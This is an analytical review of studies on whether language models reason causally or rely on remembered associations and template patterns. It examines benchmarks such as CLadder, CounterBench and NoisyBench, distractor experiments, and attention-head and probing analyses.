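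The larger drops on two other tests, e-CARE and CRASS, are much weaker evidence. e-CARE contains everyday causal questions in the style of COPA, and CRASS contains counterfactual questions. The table gives averages for the nine larger models. Retention is again the share of above-chance performance that remains after the change, assuming guessing scores 50% on CLadder and e-CARE and 25% on CRASS.

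| Test | Original (%) | Placeholders (%) | Drop (points) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, intervention | 64.2 | 57.5 | 6.7 | 53 |
| e-CARE | 81.1 | 63.0 | 18.0 | 42 |
| CRASS | 91.6 | 62.0 | 29.6 | 56 |

The drops on e-CARE and CRASS are large partly because the models' original scores were higher. More importantly, Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in the premise and the options, because neither test has a list of variables. Doing this to COPA's toe question would turn the premise into "The X1 broke his X2" and the options into "He dropped a X3 on his X4" and "He got a X5 in his X6". A reader might still choose the dropped object, because falling things can break other things, but could not tell whether it was a hammer or a feather.

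A CLadder question with placeholders still contains everything needed to answer it, unlike an everyday question, whose answer depends on what hammers, toes and socks are like. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore lose accuracy on e-CARE and CRASS when nouns are replaced, and without human scores on the renamed questions we don't know how much. Yu and Zhou found that models lost 21% of their right answers on e-CARE when up to two nouns were replaced, and 37% when eight or more were. Losing remembered associations and losing necessary information would explain this increase equally well. The same problem arises when researchers delete nouns from natural language inference questions.

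Researchers can test memory without removing the nouns by asking about events that the models have never read about. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested four models on questions based on news from after January 1, 2024. The models' training data ended earlier. All four scored lower on these questions than on COPA and e-CARE, and the best, Claude 3 Opus, got less than 70% right on the harder version. The paper attributes the drop to the models' reliance on causal knowledge from their training text. However, the harder version was meant to include misleading causal claims, so its questions may have been more difficult.

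Most of the models in *Caliper* also had to answer immediately. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning first, lost 3.2 points on CLadder's intervention questions, about half the average loss for the other large models. However, about 20% of its outputs contained no usable answer. Examples helped one of the smaller models, Qwen2.5 14B. After seeing five solved questions, it answered 72.2% of the renamed questions correctly, compared with 64.0% of the original questions without examples. It evidently didn't need the familiar names once it had seen how to solve such questions.

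The strongest models seem to score almost the same on CLadder whether or not the variables have ordinary names. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, when allowed to reason, scored 94.2% on the easy questions, 94.1% on those with nonsense words and 95.2% on those that contradict common sense. A model that relied on remembered associations should have done worst on the last group.

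### Patterns in CLadder's templates

Clarke and colleagues propose instead that models get such high scores because they have learned patterns in how CLadder writes its questions. They generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the answers. It received only surface features, such as the question's length, some of its probabilities, and whether it contained words like "increase" or "not". It had no information about which variable affected which, yet it scored 87%, about as high as many language models.

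Some of the patterns are very simple, such as the one in collider-bias questions, which are about two independent causes of the same outcome. If a college admits applicants who are good at either sport or music, its students may seem to have one talent or the other but not both, although neither talent affects the other. In CLadder, the correct answer to these questions is always no if the question asks whether one cause affects the other and always yes if it asks whether one does not affect the other, so a program can get them all right by checking for "not".

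Other patterns are closer to real reasoning. In CLadder's questions about average effects, comparing the first two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer. In one question, an alarm rings for 42% of people who don't drink coffee and 66% of those who do, and the model must decide whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. Comparing the two figures is correct if nothing else influences both coffee drinking and the alarm. If something does, the comparison is a shortcut, because the model should adjust for that influence. Some of these questions supply as many as seven probabilities, but the first two are still usually enough. A model that skips the adjustment therefore seldom loses marks on CLadder, much as a model that ignores whether the question asks for a cause or an effect seldom loses marks on COPA.

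This shows that a program can score well on CLadder without formal causal reasoning. It is harder to determine whether language models do this. Clarke and colleagues point out that many public repositories contain copies of CLadder's questions, that newer models do better, and that another group saw OpenAI's o4-mini produce CLadder-style text unprompted. They also fine-tuned four open models on CLadder questions. All four scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning, above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. But newer models do better on most tasks, and fine-tuning could have taught the models to solve the problems as well as to spot the patterns.

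The scores by question type don't fit the explanation very well:

| Question type | Random forest (%) | GPT-5.2, reasoning (%) | GPT-5.5, reasoning (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.8 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| Average effect | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Collider bias | 100 | 58.6 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Counterfactual without chance | 48.6 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 93.4 |

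The language models did well on different types of CLadder question than a pattern-matcher would. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should do best on collider bias, where the pattern is simplest, but GPT-5.2 scored only 58.6% on these questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on them than on any other type. On counterfactual questions where the outcome is certain once the causes are known, the random forest found no usable pattern, but the language models answered about 90% correctly. They may have learned subtler patterns that the random forest could not detect.

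### Deleting the graph and the numbers

Clarke and colleagues then removed information that a formal solution requires. When they deleted the background conditions, the description of the causal graph, or both, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

This shows that the models can score well without the graph, but they may still use it when it is given. Results from partial-input baselines have the same limitation. A reader without the graph can often guess it from the variable names or the probabilities supplied. In the coffee question, most readers would compare the two figures whether or not they knew the graph, and they would usually be right.

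Deleting probabilities should lower scores more. Clarke and colleagues removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. They expected scores of about 50% because the answers could no longer be calculated, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

A few questions remain answerable after such deletions. In some of CLadder's graphs, for instance, one variable cannot affect another, so a reader could tell from the graph alone that the effect is zero. A reader could also still answer the collider-bias questions from their wording. But there are only 432 of those, and a model that got all of them right and guessed on the rest would score about 52%. Scores of 61% to 71% suggest that the models got many answers from something other than a calculation.

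Clarke and colleagues used questions with ordinary names, so the models could have been relying on either remembered associations or patterns in the templates. A model given no numbers can still answer that smoking raises the chance of cancer, and CLadder's stories often agree with common sense. In its easy questions, the effects always run in the same direction within a story, so recognising the story is often enough to answer correctly. Deleting the probabilities and replacing the names with placeholders at the same time would separate the two explanations. Scores would fall to 50% if the models had been relying on what they remembered about the subjects, and stay high if they had been relying on the wording of the templates.

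The models' guesses without the numbers don't show how they answer when they have them. With the numbers, GPT-5.5 did just as well on the questions that contradict common sense as on the others.

Clarke and colleagues also removed single tokens, which are words or parts of words, from questions about the overall probability of an event. They asked GPT-5.2 each version 100 times. The model always answered one question correctly, but was almost always wrong after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several unimportant tokens raised this to nearly 100%.

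Clarke and colleagues see this much instability as a sign that the model relies on superficial patterns. It might also arise because the model did the arithmetic without writing out the steps. Questions of this type require combining several percentages, and GPT-5.2 answered 74.9% of them correctly without reasoning and 99.1% with it. If the token experiment used the model without reasoning, as its label suggests, small differences in wording may have changed answers the model gave with low confidence. Neither explanation involves topic similarity, because deleting "hard" barely changes the question's topic.

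### Conflicting results on CounterBench

If models had learned to reason rather than to recognise CLadder's templates, they should also do well on similar questions from another source. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench, which Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) designed to measure counterfactual reasoning by formal rules. It uses abstract names so that prior knowledge is of little help.

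Nine versions of OpenAI's models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing would score 50%. The random forest scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that high scores on CLadder do not carry over to other tests.

*The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports CounterBench scores between 76.7% and 85.7% for six leading models. One of them, GPT-5.5, scored 83.6% there, but in Clarke and colleagues' experiment it scored 51.9% without reasoning and 50.3% with it.

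The prompt probably explains part of the difference, because Clarke and colleagues had the models answer in one word. Chen and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o scored 52.8% on CounterBench with a standard prompt, but 75.8% and 89.4% with two prompts that made it work step by step. Its near-chance score of 52.2% in Clarke and colleagues' later study is therefore unsurprising, since it could not write out any steps before answering.

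It is harder to explain why reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5, since a reasoning model can work through a problem before it writes its one-word answer. The same reasoning setting raised its CLadder score from 81.4% to 94.7%. It is also odd that models as different as Qwen2.5 3B and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored within three points of 50%. A fault in how the experiment presented the questions or read the answers could produce this pattern. A faulty answer key is less likely, because the random forest and the fine-tuned models did much better than chance.

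No one appears to have published a reply to Clarke and colleagues. Until someone repeats the experiment and lets these models write out their reasoning, their near-chance scores are poor evidence that they can't solve CounterBench.

High scores on CounterBench don't prove that language models reason, either. The random forest's 79.1% suggests that CounterBench shares some surface patterns with CLadder, and GPT-5.5's 83.6% is only slightly higher. Fine-tuning on CLadder also raised the four open models' CounterBench scores from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. The models could have learned patterns common to both tests or a method that works on both.

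### Open-ended questions

A model that has to write its own answer can't choose the most similar option or guess between yes and no. *The Illusion of What If* mainly tests models this way, with 220 open-ended questions about science, history and society. Another language model breaks each answer into claims, checks whether the answer supports the links between them, and grades the answer against a list of points that a good explanation should cover.

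GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6 out of 100, and the other five models scored between 52.0 and 59.1. Answers that only restated the question in other words scored 6.0, so staying on topic added little to a score. Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault for every model was a missing or unsupported causal step, which affected 49% of these answers from GPT-5.5 and 70% of those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

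A model that knows which events belong together but not how one leads to another would likely mention plausible consequences without connecting them, but a hurried expert might do the same. The grader had instructions to reject any link that an answer left implicit, so the model may have been able to supply some of the missing steps if asked. In *The Illusion of What If*, a prompt designed for causal questions raised GPT-5.5's score by 2.6 points, which gives this some support, though the gain was small compared with the distance to a perfect score.

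## Misleading passages and models that reason before answering

Clarke and colleagues deleted information that models needed. Other researchers add text that models should ignore, such as a passage on the same subject that doesn't help answer the question. This kind of distractor is part of the text the model reads, unlike an extra answer option that copies the premise. It can cause a mistake even if the model uses none of its content, because extra text can affect how the model handles the rest of the prompt. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in doing so they may reject the distractor or build on it.

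### Sentences that resemble the question

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, introduced this kind of test using SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They changed names, numbers and other words in each question, made up an answer, and combined the two into a statement, which they added to the paragraph after crowd workers corrected its grammar. For example, for a question about which city Tesla moved to in 1880 (the right answer is Prague), they added that Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881.

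With one such sentence added, the average F1 score of 16 models fell from 75.4% to 46.6% (F1 here gives partial credit for answers that share words with the right one). People's scores fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%. A harsher version used whichever of up to five sentences lowered a model's score most, and the models averaged 36.4%. For four of the models, 96.6% of the wrong answers that replaced right ones in this version came from the added sentence.

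Some of the drop in scores had nothing to do with the added text resembling the question. Jia and Liang also had a program search for meaningless ten-word strings that lowered these four models' scores. Strings that could include words from the question reduced the average score from about 76% to 6.7%, and strings of only common English words reduced it to 46.1%.

### Unneeded facts in a chain of steps

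A model that reasons in steps can start using irrelevant material long before it answers. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) tested this with arithmetic problems in *First Heuristic Then Rational*. In a typical problem, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy has 2 more than Walter, and the model must work out how many Judy has. They added one unnecessary fact to each problem, either about an unrelated person or about someone such as "Judy's mother", whose description repeats a name from the question. The prompt also included four solved examples whose solutions used only the necessary facts.

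The table shows how often each model used the unneeded fact in 76 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and in problems generated from a template.

| Model | GSM8K, unrelated name (%) | GSM8K, repeated name (%) | Generated, unrelated name (%) | Generated, repeated name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 18.4 | 57.9 | 10.3 | 42.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.2 | 69.7 | 32.6 | 67.7 |
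| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 67.1 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | 21.1 | 35.5 | 0 | about 0 |

PaLM 2 and Llama 2 were clearly more likely to use an unneeded fact when it contained a repeated name. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed this effect only on GSM8K. Using the fact often didn't lead to a wrong answer, because a model can work out how many apples Judy's mother has and then ignore the result. On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy was 85.5% with an unrelated name and 84.2% with a repeated one, but GPT-3.5's fell from 81.6% to 64.5%.

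Aoki and colleagues then used five-step problems to find out when models are most likely to be misled. They gave each model the correct steps up to a certain point and recorded whether it used the fact it needed or a distractor next. Both facts mentioned the person from the previous step, but the distractor also repeated the name in the question. The models chose the distractor more often when more steps remained before the answer. This pattern was clearest for PaLM 2 and GPT-4.

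Aoki and colleagues suggest that models can plan only a few steps ahead. To choose correctly at an early step, a model has to trace the chain of facts back from the question, and if the chain is too long, it may rely on the shared name instead. But every problem had five steps, so a model closer to the answer also had more correct steps in its context, which may have helped it continue correctly. Testing problems of different lengths would separate the two explanations.

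### NoisyBench

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on a much wider range of tasks. Their test, NoisyBench, contains 2,766 questions from 11 datasets. Each question appears in four versions: by itself, after random documents, after random conversations between users and chatbots, and after a passage that resembles the question but should not help to answer it. Three of the datasets already included such passages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them for the others.

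| Model | Question alone | Random documents | Random chats | Similar passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

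Similar passages lowered every model's score the most, but random text also lowered every score, so only the additional loss can be evidence that similarity matters. The averages in the table are harmonic means, which give extra weight to low scores. By the ordinary mean, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2% on the questions alone, 74.2% with random documents, 67.3% with random chats and 57.0% with similar passages. Similarity could therefore account for 10 to 17 points of its 23-point fall, depending on whether random chats or random documents are the better comparison.

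Gemini 2.5 Pro's additional loss came from only five of the 11 datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Random documents (%) | Similar passage (%) | Additional loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultihopRAG | Combining facts from several documents | 81.0 | 33.0 | 48.0 |
| MuSiQue | Combining facts from several documents | 85.0 | 37.4 | 47.6 |
| TauBench, retail | Customer service | 70.4 | 25.2 | 45.2 |
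| BBEH-Mini | Logic | 66.3 | 35.2 | 31.1 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 90.0 | 60.5 | 29.5 |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 72.0 | 69.8 | 2.2 |
| SealQA | Search questions | 65.1 | 64.0 | 1.1 |
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 81.3 | 83.2 | −1.9 |
| Survival instinct | Alignment | 79.3 | 82.5 | −3.2 |
| TauBench, airline | Customer service | 40.0 | 44.0 | −4.0 |
| Self-awareness | Alignment | 85.4 | 92.1 | −6.7 |

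On the other six datasets, the similar passages did slightly less harm on average than the random documents. The effect also varied between models. On MultihopRAG, similar passages reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 33.0%, but gpt-oss-120b still scored 72.4%, and DeepSeek-R1 did better with similar passages (63.3%) than with random documents (41.0%). If models generally tended to follow similar text, the losses should have been more consistent.

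### Could a careful reader make the same mistake?

A passage might mislead a model because it seems to contain evidence, and a careful reader might use that evidence too. Lee and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model check that no passage changed or revealed the right answer, and they removed 2.7% of the examples. But they report no human scores, and one of their examples suggests the check was not strict enough.

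The example comes from BBQ, which tests whether models fall back on stereotypes when they lack information. Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar have refused to sign a school permission slip, and the question is who strictly obeys their husband. The right answer is that there is not enough information. Judging by the model's written reasoning, the added passage told stories about the same people, including one in which Noor listened to her husband and accepted his view. The model chose Noor. The model was wrong to treat one story as proof of strict obedience, but anyone who took the passage as part of the question would have had some reason to choose her.

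If this explanation is right, models should lose little additional accuracy on problems that already contain everything needed to solve them. The AIME results mostly fit, since for six of the seven models similar passages were on average no more harmful than random documents, though DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.4% with similar passages and 69.8% with random documents. The distractors for AIME were also shorter than those for other datasets, which may have hidden some of the effect. The BBEH-Mini results fit less well. Its puzzles also contain the information needed to solve them, but Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an additional 31.1 points.

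In a separate experiment, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026, *MisleadQA*) measured how much it matters whether a misleading passage makes a false claim about the question. They wrote two misleading passages for each of 959 questions. For a question about California's minimum wage at the start of 2015, one passage could correctly give the 2016 wage, and the other could falsely give that figure as the 2015 wage. Both passages support the same wrong answer in very similar wording.

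Six open models answered without reasoning first. On questions they got right without a passage, the true passage about the wrong year, place or subject led them to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time, and the false passage did so 75.4% of the time. A model that followed any closely related passage would have made both mistakes about equally often. The false passage is also hard to count as a test of reasoning, since a person who didn't know the wage couldn't detect the error.

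When Wang and colleagues added a correct passage, the figures fell to 0.9% and 21.0%. The 0.9% could still come from matching words, because the correct passage shares the year with the question and the true but misleading passage does not. Asked separately whether the misleading passage applied to the question, the models correctly said no only 62.4% of the time. Even in those cases, the passage led them to the wrong answer on 20.3% of the questions they had previously got right.

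### Does greater similarity do more harm?

If similarity itself misleads models, more similar passages should reduce accuracy more. Lee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each question and its distractor and sorted the pairs into five groups. Accuracy fell and the models' written reasoning grew longer from the least similar group to the most similar. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so input length doesn't explain the increase. Lee and colleagues conclude that models mistake similar text for useful information.

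But the five groups mix all three kinds of distractor. The least similar group is probably mostly random text, and the most similar group mostly passages written or chosen to be confusing. So the trend may show again that confusing passages are harder than random ones, without showing that similarity is the reason. Sorting the pairs by similarity within each kind of distractor would be a better test.

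When Lee and colleagues compared several answers to the same question, the longer answers were less accurate if the prompt included a similar passage. Longer reasoning might give the passage more opportunity to mislead the model, or the model might write more when it is already having trouble with the question.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, provide better evidence that passages on the same topic harm a model's answers more than other text does. They kept the prompt length fixed, at up to 128,000 tokens, and always included a passage with the right answer. The rest of the text was repeated filler or random Wikipedia passages, and they replaced some of it with passages that a search program had found for the question. Another model removed any of these that contained the answer.

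Accuracy fell as the share of these passages rose, and much of the fall came early. In one set of questions, replacing the first 10% of the filler caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss. Gao and colleagues explain this as competition for the model's attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token from a related passage competed with the right passage about 340 times as strongly as a token of filler. If related passages make up 10% of the added text, they account for

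0.1 × 340 / (0.1 × 340 + 0.9) ≈ 97%

of the competition, so adding more of them makes little difference.

This experiment varies the amount of related text, not how closely related it is. The search program also ranks passages by the words they share with the question, so the result may depend on word overlap as much as on topic.

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, varied the similarity of distractors while keeping their number fixed. On average across five open models, more similar distractors lowered accuracy on mathematics problems and especially on analogies, but not on problems that required following a chain of changes from one thing to another.

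The analogy task shows why similar distractors can do harm. The model sees pairs such as France and Paris with symbols attached, and has to work out the rule for the symbols. A similar distractor contains the same kind of pair but follows a different rule, so it points to a different answer. In the chain task, similar distractors did no harm because the question names the things to follow, so it was still clear which chain mattered.

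Closely related text can even help. In an example from *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a model completes "The capital of Germany is". Adding "Computers are useful" lowered the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1, and saying that the capital of Germany is Munich lowered it by 2.6. Adding "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8. The sentence about France is much closer in topic to the prompt than the one about computers, but it shows what kind of answer is needed without suggesting a different capital for Germany.

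### Rewarding a model for finding useful evidence

If models lose accuracy because they fail to separate useful text from distractors, training them to separate the two should help. Lee and colleagues built a training set in which some questions came with distractors, some with helpful hints and some with both. They trained three models with reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers. In a second version of the training, which they call Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), a model received an extra reward for copying or restating the helpful information in a marked part of its output. Another model checked whether the model being trained had found the right information.

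| Model | Similar passage, before training | Similar passage, answer reward | Similar passage, RARE | Random documents, before training | Random documents, answer reward | Random documents, RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 | 11.6 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 | 45.5 | 46.2 | 47.6 |

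The paper gives Qwen3-4B's last average as 55.5, but its scores on the 11 datasets average 44.6, the figure shown in the table. The two Qwen models' scores before training also differ between this table and the main results, so only comparisons within this table are reliable.

Rewarding right answers produced most of the improvement with similar passages for the two smaller models. The training questions included distractors, so a model that followed them would have earned less reward. Chen and colleagues argued that rewarding right answers favors shortcuts, but their argument applies when a shortcut earns as much reward as reasoning.

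The extra reward for finding evidence added about two points for each model with similar passages, and between 1.4 and 6.5 points with random documents. It also reduced the share of written reasoning that followed a distractor. The reward seems to have trained the models to ignore irrelevant text of any kind, because training that mainly reduced their reliance on similarity should have helped more with similar passages than with random ones.

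### Reasoning models released in 2026

Newer reasoning models can still lose a lot of accuracy to misleading documents. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, at high reasoning effort. The model scored 70.8% when given only the documents it needed. Adding outdated documents lowered its score to 64.6%, and three progressively stronger mixtures of distractors lowered it to 55.6%, 43.1% and 34.0%. The prompts were all roughly similar in length, so the content of the distractors must explain most of the drop from 64.6% to 34.0%.

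An outdated document may mislead a model for reasons other than similarity, because it supports an answer that used to be right, as with the minimum wage for the wrong year. Filtering the documents raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 34.0% to 43.1% with the strongest mixture and from 43.1% to 57.6% with the next strongest, so the model's own reasoning had not removed all of the avoidable distraction.

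Grok 4.7's results with deleted nouns gave weak evidence that reasoning makes models less dependent on cues, but a study of questions about images suggests the opposite. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compared models trained to reason with the models they were based on. The reasoning models generally referred to irrelevant details more often, and more of these references occurred in wrong answers. Some of the difference may arise because reasoning models write more and so have more chances to mention any detail.

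## Inside the models, and a comparison with people

A model's written reasoning can mention a detail that had no effect on its answer, or leave out one that did. Researchers test more directly what an answer depends on by changing one word of the input, or one part of the model's internal calculation, and measuring how the output changes.

### Hiding one word at a time

Han and Wang did this with "He spoke into the microphone", the right answer to the question about the man's voice in the auditorium. They scored each word's importance as the relative change in the answer's log probability:

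importance = |log p − log p′| / |log p|

Here p is the answer's probability with the word visible, and p′ is its probability with the word hidden. The highest-scoring words were "He" and "spoke" for DeBERTa and "microphone" for the retrained version.

These scores can rank the words within one sentence, but they are less useful for comparing models. If hiding a word lowers p from 0.90 to 0.80, its importance is about 1.1. If hiding it lowers a more confident model's p from 0.99 to 0.97, its importance is about 2.0, even though the drop is smaller.

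The example shows that two versions of a model can give the same answer while depending on different words. It is weaker evidence that DeBERTa answered for a bad reason. Both alternatives in the original question begin with "He", so that word is unlikely to explain why DeBERTa preferred one of them. "Spoke" is a sensible clue, since speaking produces a voice. Hiding "microphone" may have had little effect because the other words already gave enough information. Supporting a general claim about DeBERTa would require scores for all 500 questions and people's judgments of which words matter.

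### People and models on the same questions

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and models 433 short items about everyday events. In one item, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". The official answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. In another version, the reader learns that the soup gets colder and chooses whether it was on the table or the stove. Other items are about things that spill or break, or about where a landmark is after someone turns around.

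The 142 people averaged 71%. Of the 46 models, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, while Gemma 4 31B did about as well as people. The smaller Gemma 4 12B scored 61%, but its results matched people's most closely. Studdiford and Lupyan divided the items into 11 categories with two kinds of question each. Across these 22 groups, the correlation between people's accuracy and Gemma 4 12B's preference for the right answer was 0.89.

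People scored 92% on items in which an action changed an object, as when someone pours water into a cup, and 79% on similar items in which the object stayed the same. They scored 75% when judging whether a distant city was in front of or behind Ali, and 67% when judging the same for a nearby painting. Gemma 4 12B showed the same differences.

Guessing does not seem to be the main cause of these errors. In a second group of 70 people, those who did well the first time also tended to do well when they saw questions again (a correlation of 0.60), and some people wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

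On the soup item, only 31% of people chose "colder". Someone answering by association would choose "warmer", because soup, stoves and warmth go together. Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for how common the three-word sequences in each item were and how predictable the text was to GPT-2, an older language model, but they did not measure how similar each answer was to the scenario. People's errors could therefore come from similarity or from some other use of the subject matter.

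When the question gave the outcome, 95% of people correctly chose "table". Studdiford and Lupyan see this as a sign that people apply the same knowledge inconsistently, but a consistent person could give both answers. Suppose someone thinks that soup has a 40% chance of getting colder on the table and a 1% chance on the stove. That person should choose "warmer" for soup on the table. If told that the soup got colder, they should choose "table", because soup is 40 times as likely to get colder there as on the stove.

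### Coffee, stew and the official answers

Studdiford and Lupyan also wrote sets of items that differed in a single noun. In one set, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder after Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Gemma 4 12B's answers depended on the noun even more than people's did.

The noun may change the right answer, so this isn't clear evidence of pattern matching. Coffee on a table is usually hot and cooling down. People normally cook stew on a stove, so a reader may assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat it. The items don't give a starting temperature. The official answer is also "colder" for steak, fish, chicken and water, but a steak from the refrigerator would get warmer on a table.

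Some other official answers are plainly wrong. In one item, a painting to Ali's left moves left, and the official answer is that it ends up on his right. In another, Mark starts north of Milwaukee and ends up northeast of it, and the official answer is that he went west. About 70% of people answered each of these questions correctly and were marked wrong. A few such items can't explain most of people's errors, but they mean that 71% slightly underestimates people's accuracy.

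The sets about empty containers and compass directions are fairer. If Ali knocks over an empty teapot or an empty jar, the table should stay dry. People were about twice as likely to say that the teapot made the table wet as to say that the jar did. Turning around doesn't move a landmark from north to south, whether the landmark is a mountain or a painting.

### Swapping and removing attention heads

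Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of the models that produced these patterns. They studied attention heads, components that collect information from other words in the text and add it to the vector for the current word. Their method sorts the heads by what they respond to:

1. Start with an item such as "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around."
2. Write three versions that change the content but not the answer, for example by replacing the painting with a vase. Write three more that change the relation and therefore the answer, for example by replacing "North" with "South".
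3. Run the model on one of these versions and save the output of a single head.
4. Run the model on the original item again, with the saved output in place of that head's normal output.
5. Measure how far the right answer's lead over the wrong one falls.

The lead is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. Suppose it is normally 4.0. If a head's output from the "vase" version lowers it to 3.9 and its output from the "South" version lowers it to 2.5, the changes are 0.1 and 1.5. This head responds mainly to the relation, so it counts as abstraction-sensitive. A head with the opposite result counts as content-sensitive. Studdiford and Lupyan averaged these changes over all the items and ranked the heads by the difference between the two averages.

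To cover 15 models, the researchers estimated the changes from each head's direct contribution to the answer scores. In a separate check, such estimates agreed well with the effects of removing individual heads. The published formula averages increases and decreases together, which weakens the ranking. A head that responds strongly to content could still get a low content score if changing the noun helped on some items and hurt on others.

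They then removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, starting with the highest-ranked ones. The table compares removing content-sensitive heads with removing abstraction-sensitive or random ones. A negative number means removing content-sensitive heads did more damage. The match with people is the correlation between the model's leads and people's accuracy on the same items.

| Measure | Compared with abstraction-sensitive heads | Compared with random heads |
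|---|---|---|
| Match with people, Gemma 4 12B | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| Match with people, 15 models | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Right answer's lead, Gemma 4 12B | −0.42 | +0.65 |
| Right answer's lead, 15 models | −0.27 | −0.26 |

Removing content-sensitive heads reduced the models' match with people the most, while removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it about as little as removing random heads. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because both match patterns.

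The results for accuracy are less clear. In Gemma 4 12B, removing content-sensitive heads reduced the right answer's lead less than removing random heads did, as expected if these heads contributed to humanlike mistakes. Across the 15 models, however, removing content-sensitive heads reduced the lead more than removing random ones. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads did less damage than removing content-sensitive ones, which is also surprising because the abstraction-sensitive heads respond to the relation that determines the answer. Other heads may have supplied the same information.

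The heads' position may also explain the effect. Content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect everything that follows, while the random heads came from anywhere in the model. Removing random heads from the same layers as the content-sensitive ones would show how much of the effect comes from position.

Even if the conclusion is right, sensitivity to content covers much more than matching by similarity. An attention head that responds differently to a glass and a book may encode that glass breaks easily, which a good causal reasoner also needs to know.

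### Causal Tongue-Tie

*Causal Tongue-Tie* raises the opposite possibility, that a model works out the right answer internally and then writes the wrong one. Ding and Zhang tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 80 CLadder questions in which the evidence contradicts common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer.

To read the internal answer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's vector h at the end of the question and calculates a probability:

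p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The weights w and the constant b come from training on questions that agree with common sense. This training does not change the model itself. On the questions that contradict common sense, the probe was right at least 96.9% of the time for every model, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35.0% and 52.5% of the time.

Several controls support the probe result. Probes trained with random labels averaged only 64% to 69%, while the real probes still scored at least 91.9% at two layers that Ding and Zhang chose in advance. When they passed the vectors from intermediate layers directly to the part of the model that picks the next word, the resulting answers were close to chance, so the probe was not just detecting a yes or no that the model had already formed.

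It is less clear that the probe detected the result of causal reasoning. Each question came in two directions, such as whether smoking affects cancer and whether cancer affects smoking. A probe could learn to detect whether the two events appear in the same order in the question and the story. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels in this experiment were partly confounded with the question's format. A probe trained on one wording also averaged only 67.2% on four others.

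The written answers also do not fit the claim that the models fell back on common sense. A model that did so would get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the contradictory ones wrong. Qwen2.5 7B scored 53.7% on the ordinary questions and 50.0% on the contradictory ones. Two other models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and DeepSeek 7B, answered yes to every contradictory question.

Ding and Zhang wrote six further groups of 24 questions to separate causal direction from wording. In some, one event caused the other. In others, the two events had a common cause or merely occurred together, or the question used causal words that conflicted with the evidence. The probe for Qwen2.5 14B classified all of them correctly, and the model's own yes-or-no answers were also all correct. This is good evidence that the model can distinguish causation from association in simple text, but it shows no gap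 between the model's internal and written answers.

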